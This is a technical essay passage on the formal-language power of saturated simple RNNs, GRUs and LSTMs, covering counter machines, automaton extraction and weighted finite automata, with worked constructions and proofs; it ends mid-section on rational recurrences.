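# Saturated recurrent networks, counter machines and the choice of automaton to extract

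## Recurrent networks, automata and why an extractor must choose a class

A recurrent neural network processes a string one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, from each symbol to the next. An automaton is an older, simpler device that also processes a string symbol by symbol and updates a memory, but it follows a finite table of rules that a person can read. Extraction means building an automaton that reproduces the behaviour of a trained network, usually to make the network easier to interpret. The numbers in a network's state mean little by themselves, and Merrill (2019) complains in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* that one can rarely tell which computations such a model could perform, or which one it is performing when it works.

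Any extraction method has a target class, the kind of automaton it can return. For example, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, query a trained network and use the answers to build a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Their method can return only a DFA, whatever the network has learned. But a network might keep a running count in order to accept exactly the strings in which some a's are followed by the same number of b's. No DFA accepts exactly those strings, so any DFA extracted from this network will misclassify some strings, and someone who takes it for a description of the network will miss the counting.

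A machine with counters can do whatever a DFA can, but always searching the larger class would mean giving up a very good learning guarantee for DFAs, and such guarantees are hard to find. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987), which Weiss and colleagues use, finds the smallest DFA for a language after a number of queries that grows only polynomially, as *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) recounts. That guarantee covers only the languages that DFAs can recognise. Knowing the right class beforehand therefore helps an extractor a good deal, and the network's architecture (the form of its update equations) is available before the first query.

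### Three update equations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write a recurrent network as a function $R$ that the network applies over and over:

$$h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the symbol at position $t$. In the simplest scheme, it has a 1 in the place reserved for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. The vector $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the earlier symbols, and the starting state $h_0$ is often all zeros. After the last symbol, a decoder of one or two further layers turns the final state into accept or reject. A "language" is a set of strings, and a network recognises a language when it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string.

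Architectures differ in $R$. The simple RNN, which Elman introduced in 1990, has the plainest one:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. Tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, so every entry of the state stays in that range.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds two gates. A gate is a vector with entries between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry (written $\odot$), and so lets through anything from none to all of each entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, produces both gates. The update gate is

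$$z_t = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z)$$

and the reset gate has the same form with its own parameters:

$$r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r)$$

The network then computes a candidate for the new state,

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W^h x_t + U^h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b^h)$$

and mixes this candidate with the old state:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

The reset gate controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate, and the update gate sets the weights of the old state and the candidate in the new state.

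The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has three gates and a second vector of memory, the cell $c_t$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$
$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot g(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state to pass to the hidden state $h_t$. The function $g$ is either tanh or the identity.

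Both gated networks contain the simple RNN as a special case, so they can do anything it can. The GRU's last two equations reduce to the simple RNN's when $z_t = 0$ and $r_t = 1$, and the LSTM reduces to the simple RNN when $i_t = o_t = 1$ and $f_t = 0$.

People often treat the GRU and the LSTM as near-equivalents, and for many purposes that may be fine. But compare the two lines that update the memory. In the GRU the weights on the old state and on the proposal are $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, which add up to one. The new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 1 too. In the LSTM the weights $f_t$ and $i_t$ come from separate gates, and both can be close to 1 at once. The update is then an addition, $c_t \approx c_{t-1} + \tilde c_t$, and nothing squashes the sum. An entry of the cell can climb by one at every step and stand near 1,000 after a thousand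 symbols. In the slides for their paper Weiss and colleagues go through the gate settings for four operations on such an entry:

| Operation | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $\tilde c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| add one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| subtract one | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| leave alone | 1 | 0 | any |
| reset to zero | 0 | 0 | any |

All of these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges, which, according to Weiss and colleagues, makes them fairly easy for a network to reach and hold. A GRU can imitate counting only by holding its gates at exact values in between. For example, it could halve an entry at every a by keeping $z_t$ at ½ and the proposal at 0. But after thirty a's the entry is less than a billionth of its first value, and no gate setting doubles it again, so counting down would need a second entry. The LSTM's ability to count depends on its gates being separate. Some LSTM variants tie them together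 with $i_t = 1 - f_t$ and so can't keep an unbounded count in a single entry.

### Finite-state machines and counter machines

Formally, five things specify a DFA: a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set $Q$ of states, a state $q_0$ in which the machine starts, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. The machine starts in $q_0$, applies $\delta$ once per symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in $F$. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the languages that regular expressions describe. One example is $ab^*$, the language of strings with one a and then any number of b's.

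The language $a^nb^n$ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) is the standard example of a language that no DFA recognises. If a DFA has $|Q|$ states, then two of the $|Q| + 1$ strings $a, aa, \ldots, a^{|Q|+1}$ must lead to the same state. If these two strings are $a^i$ and $a^j$, any further input has the same result after either one, so a DFA that accepts $a^ib^i$ also accepts $a^jb^i$, which is not in the language.

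A DFA can accept a finite part of the language. One that accepts only the strings $a^nb^n$ with $n$ from 1 to 100 needs 202 states, and one with a limit of 200 needs 402. Someone who extracts such a machine gets a long table in which the short rule, *count up and then count down*, is hard to see.

The short rule needs a counter. In 1968 Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages*, worked out what machines with counters can do under limits on time and space. A $k$-counter machine is a finite-state machine with $k$ integer counters, all initially zero. At each step it reads the input symbol and tests which counters are zero. Based on these and its control state, it moves to a new control state and adds −1, 0 or +1 to each counter. It can test a counter only for zero, so it cannot distinguish 7 from 700. The machine's configuration consists of its control state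 and counter values.

Fischer and colleagues also allowed steps in which the machine computes without reading a symbol. A machine without such steps takes exactly one step per symbol, so it works in real time. With unlimited time, a machine with two counters can do anything a Turing machine can, as Merrill (2020) notes in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, but real-time counter machines are far weaker. Real-time machines are the fair comparison for recurrent networks, which ordinarily make one update per symbol and then stop.

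For their comparison with LSTMs, Weiss and colleagues define a simplified counter machine. It can also reset a counter to zero in one step, but the change to the counters depends on the current symbol alone, not on the control state or the zero tests. Their machine for $a^nb^n$ has one counter and three control states: $q_a$ for the a-phase, where it starts, $q_b$ for the b-phase, and $q_r$ for strings that have already gone wrong. Every a adds one to the counter and every b subtracts one. The control states change like this:

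| State | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | $q_a$ | $q_b$ |
| $q_b$ | $q_r$ | $q_b$ |
| $q_r$ | $q_r$ | $q_r$ |

The machine accepts if it finishes in $q_b$ with the counter at zero. On aabb it passes through these configurations:

$$(q_a, 0) \xrightarrow{a} (q_a, 1) \xrightarrow{a} (q_a, 2) \xrightarrow{b} (q_b, 1) \xrightarrow{b} (q_b, 0)$$

and accepts. On aab it stops one step earlier,

$$(q_a, 0) \xrightarrow{a} (q_a, 1) \xrightarrow{a} (q_a, 2) \xrightarrow{b} (q_b, 1)$$

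and rejects, because the counter still holds 1. The string abb ends in $q_b$ too, but at −1. The string aba falls into $q_r$ and cannot get out. (The empty string ends in $q_a$, so strictly this machine recognises $a^nb^n$ for $n \geq 1$.) No transition in the table depends on the counter, which matters only once, at the end. And the two counter operations are the first two rows of the LSTM's gate table, so an LSTM can use one entry of its cell as this machine's counter.

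### Where counter languages lie

The Chomsky hierarchy is the usual measure of a language's difficulty. It nests the regular languages inside the context-free languages, those inside the context-sensitive languages, and those inside the languages a Turing machine can enumerate. The class of real-time counter languages cuts across these levels rather than fitting between regular and context-free.

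Counter machines accept all the regular languages, since a machine may ignore its counters. They also accept the context-free language $a^nb^n$ and the language $a^nb^nc^n$, which is not context-free. For $a^nb^nc^n$, a machine needs only two counters, one that goes up on a and down on b, and another that goes up on b and down on c. The same method handles $m$ letters with $m - 1$ counters. A machine with a single stack fails on $a^nb^nc^n$ because matching the b's against the a's uses up the record of the a's, leaving nothing to check the c's against.

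Fischer and colleagues use a single counter to check whether arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where the operator comes before its arguments, are well formed. Each operator with two arguments adds one to the counter and each number subtracts one. The expression is well formed if the counter reaches −1 at the last symbol and was never negative earlier. For + × 2 3 4, the counter takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0, −1.

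Palindromes, on the other hand, are out of reach, although they are context-free and a stack deals with them easily. Take strings over a and b with an x in the middle, such as abxba. To check the second half, a machine must hold the whole first half in memory when it reaches the x, so every possible first half needs a configuration of its own. Weiss and colleagues count the configurations. After $n$ symbols a counter holds some value between $-n$ and $n$, so a machine with $k$ counters has at most

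$$|Q| \cdot (2n+1)^k$$

configurations to choose from. That number is polynomial in $n$, while the number of possible first halves is $2^n$. With three control states and one counter the machine runs short at six symbols: at most 39 configurations for 64 strings. Two different first halves $w_1$ and $w_2$ must then share a configuration, and when x and the reverse of $w_1$ follow, the machine gives both strings the same answer. One is a palindrome and the other isn't.

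Adding counters only postpones the collision, and extra time helps very little. Fischer and colleagues had already shown that a one-way machine with $k$ counters needs on the order of $2^{n/2k}$ steps for a language of this kind. Merrill also points out that a counter can check whether brackets of a single type balance, because only the number of open brackets matters. With two types, the order of the open brackets also matters, and counters cannot store it.

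### The proposal

Merrill's 2019 paper links architectures to these classes. If all of a network's parameters grow together without limit, the squashing functions turn into step functions and the network becomes a discrete machine, which later papers call the saturated network. In that limit, simple RNNs and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages, while LSTMs recognise at least the simplified counter languages. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020), Merrill, Weiss and four co-authors call saturated networks a reasonable approximation for analysing practical expressive power. Merrill adds in a 2021 survey that the capacity of the saturated network often predicts which formal languages a network learns in training.

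The saturated limit suggests extracting a counter machine from an LSTM and a finite automaton from a simple RNN or a GRU, but the architecture alone doesn't settle the choice. Merrill warned in 2019 that real networks can learn strategies that the limit excludes, so a GRU might count, at least for a while. An LSTM can count but may not need to, since a language such as $ab^*$ requires no counting.

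## What the saturated limit proves about each architecture

To saturate a network, multiply all its parameters by the same number $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit. If $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the string $x$, then *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* defines the saturated network as

$$\text{s-}M_\theta(x) = \lim_{N \to \infty} M_{N\theta}(x)$$

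A single neuron shows the effect. It computes $\sigma(wx + b)$, which scaling changes to $\sigma(N(wx + b))$. If $wx + b = 0.5$, the output is 0.62 for $N = 1$, 0.993 for $N = 10$, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ below 1 for $N = 100$. If $wx + b = -0.5$, the output goes to 0 just as fast. In the limit, only the sign of $wx + b$ matters, so the sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1, and tanh becomes a step from −1 to 1.

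The saturated network depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so $\theta$ and $2\theta$ lead to the same one. Merrill defines a network as accepting a language in the limit if its output tends to 1 on every string in the language and to 0 on every other string.

### Inputs of exactly zero

The neuron doesn't become a step when $wx + b = 0$, because its output is then $\sigma(0) = ½$ however large $N$ becomes. Merrill's 2021 survey calls the limit undefined there, although it exists and equals ½. The survey sets the case aside as having measure zero, which means that weights drawn at random would almost never produce it. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) also leaves the saturated network undefined wherever the limit does not exist.

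Weights that a person writes by hand run into this case rather easily. Merrill's first illustration in 2019 is a toy cell that reads bits $x_t$ and computes

$$h_t = \sigma(\theta_1 x_t)\, h_{t-1} + \sigma(\theta_2 x_t)$$

Merrill offers $\theta = (1, 1)$ as a setting that adds up the bits. On a 1, both gates go to 1 and $h$ rises by one. But on a 0, both gates receive an input of exactly zero and stay at ½, so $h$ becomes $½h + ½$ and no longer holds the sum. Bias terms fix this. If the first gate's input is always 1 and the second gate's input is $2x_t - 1$, then a 0 leaves $h$ unchanged and a 1 still adds one. The error doesn't affect the theorems, which assume that every gate ends up at 0 or 1, but that assumption needs checking whenever someone constructs a network to prove a point.

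### Why simple RNNs and GRUs are finite-state

Merrill's proof for the simple RNN is short. Each of the $k$ entries of the state is the output of a tanh, which is −1 or 1 in the limit. So after any number of symbols, the state is one of at most $2^k$ vectors.

Those vectors can serve as the states of a DFA. In the limit, the update equation becomes

$$h_t = \text{sgn}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where sgn gives the sign of each entry. The old vector and the current symbol together determine the new vector, and a DFA's transition function has exactly this form. The accepting states are the vectors that the decoder accepts. With one more state for the starting vector of zeros, the DFA has at most $2^k + 1$ states, and it accepts the same strings as the saturated network. Every language that a saturated simple RNN recognises is therefore regular.

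The GRU takes slightly more work, because its update mixes the old state with a candidate. In the limit each entry of the update gate $z_t$ is 0 or 1, so the mixing stops. An entry either keeps its old value or takes the candidate's value, which is −1 or 1. If $S_t$ is the set of values that one entry can have after $t$ symbols, then

$$S_0 = \{0\}, \qquad S_t \subseteq S_{t-1} \cup \{-1, 1\}$$

and no entry ever has more than three possible values, −1, 0 and 1. A GRU with $k$ entries has at most $3^k$ configurations. The 0 can only be left over from the start, and an entry that has lost it never gets it back. The reset gate affects which candidate comes up at a given step but adds no new values.

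The bound of $3^k$ depends on the exclusion of zero inputs. Suppose the GRU entry that halves at every a is also set to 1 by every b. The network can produce the gate of ½ and the candidate of 0 from inputs of exactly zero, because $\sigma(0) = ½$ and $\tanh(0) = 0$, and multiplying the weights by $N$ changes neither value. After a b and $n$ a's the entry would hold $2^{-n}$, a different value for every $n$, so the bound would fail. Merrill's definition reasonably rules this network out, because if one of the relevant weights changes even slightly, a large $N$ drives the gate to 0 or 1. With ordinary finite weights, though, a gate near ½ is not driven to 0 or 1 in this way, and Merrill's own 2019 experiments produced GRUs that count.

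### Building any DFA into a simple RNN

The proofs so far show that these networks can do no more than a DFA. With enough units, they can also recognize any language a DFA can. Merrill proves this by showing how to build a simple RNN that imitates any given DFA.

Giving each DFA state its own unit, switched on when the machine is in that state, doesn't work for every DFA because one layer of step functions can't compute every transition function. For example, the DFA that accepts strings with an even number of b's has two states, *even* and *odd*, and each b switches between them. The new state is *odd* if the old state was *even* and the symbol is b, or if the old state was *odd* and the symbol is a. This is an exclusive or, which a single threshold on a weighted sum cannot compute.

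Merrill's construction gets around this by storing more than the state. There is a unit for every pair of a state $i$ and a symbol $\alpha$, and the unit $u(i, \alpha)$ is on after step $t$ if the machine was in state $i$ before that step and the symbol it then read was $\alpha$. In other words, the network remembers the last transition, and the present state follows from it. The update rule is

$$u_t(i, \alpha) = 1 \iff x_t = \alpha \;\text{ and }\; u_{t-1}(j, \beta) = 1 \text{ for some } (j, \beta) \text{ with } \delta(j, \beta) = i$$

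Adding the relevant units evaluates the second condition, a long chain of alternatives. Only one pair can be the last transition, so exactly one unit is on at a time and the sum is either 0 or 1. The rule is therefore an *and* of two quantities, each of which is 0 or 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the standard way to compute an *and* of $m$ such quantities with one neuron. The neuron adds them, subtracts $m - 1$, and switches on if the result is positive. If only one of two quantities is 1, the result is exactly zero. A step function can be defined to output 0 there, but a saturated sigmoid would output ½. Subtracting 1.5 instead of 1 avoids the problem.

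For the even-b's machine there are four pair units. They behave like this on the string abb:

| Symbol | State before | Unit switched on | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | even | (even, a) | even |
| b | even | (even, b) | odd |
| b | odd | (odd, b) | even |

The decoder accepts if (even, a) or (odd, b) is on, since both transitions lead to *even*. A tanh unit is −1 rather than 0 when it is off, but changing the weights and biases compensates for this. There is no last transition before the first symbol, so Merrill adds a unit that starts at 0 and is 1 from then on, to mark the first step.

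In *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, Svete and Cotterell (2023) trace the idea to Minsky in 1954. Their version of the construction needs $|\Sigma||Q|$ units, one for each pair of symbol and state, so imitating the 202-state DFA that accepts $a^nb^n$ up to $n = 100$ takes 404 units. In 1995 Indyk found a much smaller construction, whose number of units grows with $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$. Svete and Cotterell also extend the equivalence from recognizing strings to language modeling, showing that simple RNNs with step functions represent exactly the probability distributions of deterministic probabilistic finite automata. Indyk's reduction in size doesn't carry over to language models, because each state of the automaton can have its own independent probabilities for the next symbol, and the network needs enough units to represent them all.

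Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple RNN can't economize by using its $k$ units as $k$ binary digits, at least in one natural version of this scheme. Suppose three units hold a binary number, positive for 1 and negative for 0, which goes up by one on one symbol and down by one on another. From 1 (001), a step up leads to 2 (010) and a step down leads to 0 (000), so the up symbol must push the middle unit higher than the down symbol does. From 3 (011), a step up leads to 4 (100) and a step down leads to 2 (010), so the up symbol must push the middle unit lower. In a simple RNN, each symbol adds a fixed vector to $Uh_{t-1}$, so the difference between the two symbols' pushes is the same in every state and can't be positive in one and negative in another. Extra units don't help. The upper bound of $2^k$ therefore doesn't mean that a network can implement every DFA of that size. A simple RNN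 can imitate an up-and-down counter with eight values, but it has to encode the values in some other way.

The same construction works for the GRU. A bias of −1 on the update gate and +1 on the reset gate sends them to 0 and 1 in the limit, which reduces the GRU's update to the simple RNN's equation. Both architectures therefore recognise exactly the regular languages.

The papers prove that saturated simple RNNs and saturated GRUs accept the same class of languages, and both state counts, $2^k$ and $3^k$, are finite. A summary of this work on a Technion website instead ranks the GRU strictly between the simple RNN and the LSTM, on the grounds that the GRU's update gate can preserve a value while a simple RNN overwrites its state at every step. But a simple RNN can also preserve a value, since a unit with a positive weight from its own previous value and no other input stays at 1 or −1 indefinitely.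 A saturated GRU may need fewer units than a simple RNN for the same DFA, but this doesn't change the class of languages it accepts.

### The LSTM's cell as a counter

In a saturated LSTM, too, every gate is 0 or 1 and every candidate is −1 or 1. The update of a single entry of the cell becomes

$$c_t = a\, c_{t-1} + b, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}, \quad b \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

where $a$ is the forget gate and $b$ is the input gate times the candidate. The entry starts at zero, so it is always an integer. A step can produce a value never seen before in only two ways, by adding one to the largest value so far or by taking one from the smallest. The number of possible values grows by at most two per symbol:

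$$|S_t| \leq |S_{t-1}| + 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |S_n| \leq 2n + 1$$

A layer with $k$ cells can then hold at most $(2n+1)^k$ different vectors after $n$ symbols. With ten units and a hundred symbols the three bounds look like this:

| Architecture | Bound on configurations | For $k = 10$, $n = 100$ | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | $2^k$ | 1,024 | 10 |
| GRU | $3^k$ | 59,049 | 16 |
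| LSTM cell | $(2n+1)^k$ | about $10^{23}$ | 77 |

The bits in the last column are what later papers call space complexity. For simple RNNs and GRUs this number does not depend on the length of the input, and for LSTMs it grows with the logarithm of the length. (The LSTM's next update reads $h_t$ rather than $c_t$, so a full description of the network also needs its output gates. These add one bit per cell and do not change the growth.)

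The architectures differ in how the number of configurations grows with input length, not in how large it is at any given length. A simple RNN with 100 units may have $2^{100}$ configurations, about $10^{30}$, which is more than the ten-cell LSTM has at a hundred symbols. The theorem implies that some DFA describes the wide network exactly, but a DFA of that size is too large to read. The LSTM's number of configurations grows with input length, but too slowly for it to remember its whole input. From a length of 85 on, there are more strings of a's and b's than a ten-cell LSTM has configurations, even counting output gates, so some strings must lead to the same configuration. The same argument shows that counter machines cannot recognise palindromes.

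Merrill's bound limits how much memory a saturated LSTM could have. The example below is a saturated LSTM with three cells that uses its memory to recognise $a^nb^n$ for $n \geq 1$. The quantity $[a]$ is 1 if the current symbol is a and 0 otherwise, and $[b]$ is defined likewise for b. The output gates stay at 1 and $g$ is the identity, so $h_t = c_t$.

- The *counter* has both gates at $\sigma(N)$, which tends to 1, and the candidate $\tanh(N([a] - [b]))$. It adds one at every a and subtracts one at every b.
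- The *flag* records whether a b has appeared. Its forget gate is $\sigma(N([a] - [b]))$, its input gate is $\sigma(N([b] - [a]))$ and its candidate is $\tanh(N)$. A b sets it to 1, and an a leaves it as it was.
- The *error* cell has its forget gate at $\sigma(N)$, the candidate $\tanh(N)$, and the input gate $\sigma(N(2[a] + 2\,\text{flag}_{t-1} - 3))$. This gate opens only if an a arrives when the flag is already 1.

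No gate or candidate ever receives an input of zero. On aabb the network goes through the following steps, with the forget gate, input gate and candidate listed in that order:

| Symbol | Counter: $f, i, \tilde c$ | Counter | Flag: $f, i, \tilde c$ | Flag | Error: $f, i, \tilde c$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| a | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
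| a | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| b | 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| b | 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

A two-layer decoder accepts a string if the counter lies between −½ and ½ and the flag minus the error is above ½. All these conditions hold here. On abba the counter also finishes at zero, after going through 1, 0 and −1, but the last a opens the error cell's input gate, so the decoder rejects the string.

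The counter's column matches the sequence of values in the counter machine for $a^nb^n$, and the other two cells serve as its control states. Weiss and colleagues sketch a similar construction for their simplified counter machines in general, in which some cells serve as counters and the rest of the network implements the finite control.

### The hierarchy of 2019 and its revision

Put together, the results give Merrill's hierarchy. RL stands for the regular languages, SCL for the languages of simplified counter machines, and $L(\cdot)$ for what a saturated architecture recognises:

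$$\text{RL} = L(\text{simple RNN}) = L(\text{GRU}) \subsetneq \text{SCL} \subseteq L(\text{LSTM}) \subseteq \text{CL}$$

The inclusion in the middle is strict because a simplified counter machine recognises $a^nb^n$ and a DFA doesn't. The next step follows from Weiss and colleagues' construction. The last step, the upper bound on the LSTM, has a more complicated history.

In the current version of the 2019 paper, CL is the class of real-time log-space languages. A machine for such a language takes one step per symbol and uses $O(\log n)$ bits of memory on inputs of length $n$. A saturated LSTM meets this definition because it has only polynomially many configurations, which take $O(\log n)$ bits to tell apart. An earlier version gave the bound as "real-time counter languages" without defining them. According to a footnote in the revised paper, that claim may or may not hold, depending on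 how one defines a counter language.

The older argument, still on Merrill's web page *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, is that the counter languages are an upper bound because the saturated cell, $ac_{t-1} + b$, is updated the way a counter machine updates a counter. The equation shows what can happen to a cell in one step, but not how the network sets $a$ and $b$. A saturated LSTM can set them in more ways than a classical counter machine, which can only test whether a counter is zero. The LSTM feeds its cells through a weighted sum and a step function, so it can test whether a counter is above 5, for example, or whether one counter is larger than another.

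In 2020 Merrill proved that counter machines that can compare a counter with any constant recognise the same languages as those that can test only for zero, provided the machine's updates may depend on its control state and its tests. Merrill takes this to suggest that much of what a saturated LSTM can do lies within the general counter languages, but adds that the result doesn't prove that all of it does.

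A proof might fail at comparisons between two counters. A counter machine could store their difference in a third counter and check its sign, but this stops working when the LSTM resets one of the two counters to zero. The difference then has to change by whatever amount that counter held, and a counter machine can only add fixed amounts or reset to zero. A cleverer simulation might succeed, but the step from the update equation to the class of languages needs more argument than the web page gives.

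Ackerman and Cybenko (2020) repeat the unrevised claim in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*. They restate the hierarchy with "all counter languages" as the upper bound on the LSTM, and define counter machines only informally. By 2021 Merrill was more careful, writing in that year's survey that saturated LSTMs "closely resemble" counter automata.

For extraction from a saturated simple RNN or GRU, the theorem identifies which class of automata to search and guarantees that the right one is in it. For a saturated LSTM, the only guaranteed class is log-space, which limits the machine's memory but doesn't specify the form of its rules. The classes of counter machines have rules an extractor could search for, but the theorems don't guarantee that these classes include the machine the LSTM implements.

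### From infinite weights back to finite ones

Theorem A.1 of the 2019 paper connects the limit of infinite weights to real networks, whose weights are finite. If a network accepts a language in the limit, then for any length $m$ there are finite weights that make the network give the right answer on every string shorter than $m$, once its output is rounded to 0 or 1.

The proof is short. The output on any one string tends to the correct 0 or 1, so beyond some scale it stays within ½ of the correct value and rounds correctly. Different strings may need different scales, but an alphabet has only finitely many strings shorter than $m$, so multiplying the weights by the largest of their scales works for all of them.

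Across strings of every length, the required scales may have no maximum. In the counter cell above, for example, a finite $N$ makes the forget gate $1 - \epsilon$ instead of 1, where $\epsilon$ is roughly $e^{-N}$, so the cell loses a fraction $\epsilon$ of its count at every step. Over the $2n$ steps of $a^nb^n$ it holds $n/2$ on average, so it loses about $n^2\epsilon$ in total and ends near $-n^2\epsilon$ instead of 0. Once the final count falls below −½, it rounds to −1, as if the string had one b too many.

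| $N$ | Fraction lost per step | First $n$ for which $a^nb^n$ ends nearer to −1 than to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 106 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | about 15,600 |

Every network in the sequence miscounts on some string, although the limit recognises $a^nb^n$ perfectly. Larger weights move the failure to longer strings, and the required $N$ grows only like $2 \ln n$, so a weight of about 28 is enough for a million a's. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes an LSTM for $a^nb^n$ with hand-set weights, whose gates are saturated to stop the counter from leaking.

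For the finite-state constructions, one can prove a stronger result than Theorem A.1, since one finite set of weights can imitate the DFA on strings of every length. Suppose that every unit of a simple RNN is within some small distance of −1 or 1. The inputs to the next step are then slightly off, but they still have the right signs if the construction keeps all of them well away from zero. A large enough $N$ returns each unit to within the same small distance of −1 or 1, so the error never builds up. The squashing function therefore corrects errors at each step. No squashing function acts on an LSTM's cell, which allows the cell to count but also leaves its errors uncorrected.

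Computer arithmetic blurs the distinction somewhat. Mathematically, a sigmoid or tanh never reaches the ends of its range for any finite input. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) points this out, then adopts finite-precision versions of both functions that do reach them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 17. A forget gate whose weights are large enough to push its input past that point loses nothing, and the counter stays exact until the count grows too big for the number format.

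## Which counter machine? Counter awareness, weighted automata and decoders

An extractor that looks for a counter machine still has several kinds to choose from, which differ in what may influence an update. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill's 2020 paper on counter automata and Weiss and colleagues define these variants:

| Machine | A counter's update may depend on | The next control state may depend on |
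|---|---|---|
| Simplified | current symbol | symbol, control state, zero tests |
| Window-restricted | last $w$ symbols | last $w$ symbols |
| State-restricted | symbol, control state | symbol, control state |
| General | symbol, control state, zero tests | symbol, control state, zero tests |
| Threshold | symbol, control state, tests of the form $c \leq m$ | symbol, control state, tests of the form $c \leq m$ |

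A machine is counter-aware if the current counter values can influence its next update. General and threshold machines are counter-aware. In window-restricted and state-restricted machines, the counters affect only the final decision. The simplified machine falls in between, because its zero tests can change the control state but never the counters.

These differences affect which languages a machine can recognise. Merrill proves that no simplified machine recognises $a^mb^{2m}$, the strings made of a run of a's followed by twice as many b's. On a string $a^mb^l$, a counter that never resets holds $u_a m + u_b l$, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are −1, 0 or 1. A zero test on such a counter can check whether $l = m$, but not whether $l = 2m$. A state-restricted machine can recognise the language by adding one at every a and subtracting one at every second b, using its control state to keep track of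 which b's those are.

Merrill shows that allowing general machines to add constants larger than one doesn't make them more powerful, and that limiting them to a single control state doesn't make them weaker, since extra counters can record the state instead.

*A Formal Hierarchy* classifies architectures by their space complexity and by whether weighted finite automata can compute their state. Space complexity ranks the LSTM above the simple RNN and the GRU. The second criterion is closely related to counter awareness.

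### Weighted finite automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) gives each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each state $q$ has an initial weight $\lambda(q)$ and a final weight $\rho(q)$, and each transition has a weight $\tau$. Several paths through the automaton can read the same string. The score of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the string's number is the sum over all paths:

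$$A[x] = \sum_{q_0, \ldots, q_n} \lambda(q_0) \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \tau(q_{t-1}, x_t, q_t) \right) \rho(q_n)$$

Two states are enough to compute the number of a's minus the number of b's, written $\#_a - \#_b$. Every path with a nonzero score starts in state $p$ and ends in state $q$. Each state has a loop of weight 1 on each symbol, and the transition from $p$ to $q$ has weight 1 on a and −1 on b. Each of these paths crosses from $p$ to $q$ exactly once, so there is one path for each symbol of the string. For aab, the three paths score 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1.

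The Hankel matrix of a function $f$ on strings has a row for every prefix $u$ and a column for every suffix $v$, and the entry is $f(uv)$. The matrix is infinite. A corner of it for $\#_a - \#_b$, with $\epsilon$ for the empty string, looks like this:

| | $\epsilon$ | a | b | aa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| b | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

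Every row is the first row plus a constant. Two rows are therefore enough to produce all the others by addition and scaling, so the matrix has rank 2.

According to a theorem of Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974), a function has a WFA exactly when its Hankel matrix has finite rank. The rank equals the number of states the WFA needs (Merrill, 2021), which is two in this example. A WFA with $n$ states gives a matrix of rank at most $n$. After reading a prefix, it has $n$ running totals, one for the paths that have reached each state. The value of the full string is a linear combination of these totals, with coefficients that depend only on the suffix, so every row of the matrix is a linear combination of $n$ fixed rows.

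Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, brought this theory to neural networks. They call a recurrence rational if a WFA can compute each entry of the state. Their motivating example is a network whose cell follows

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + u_t$$

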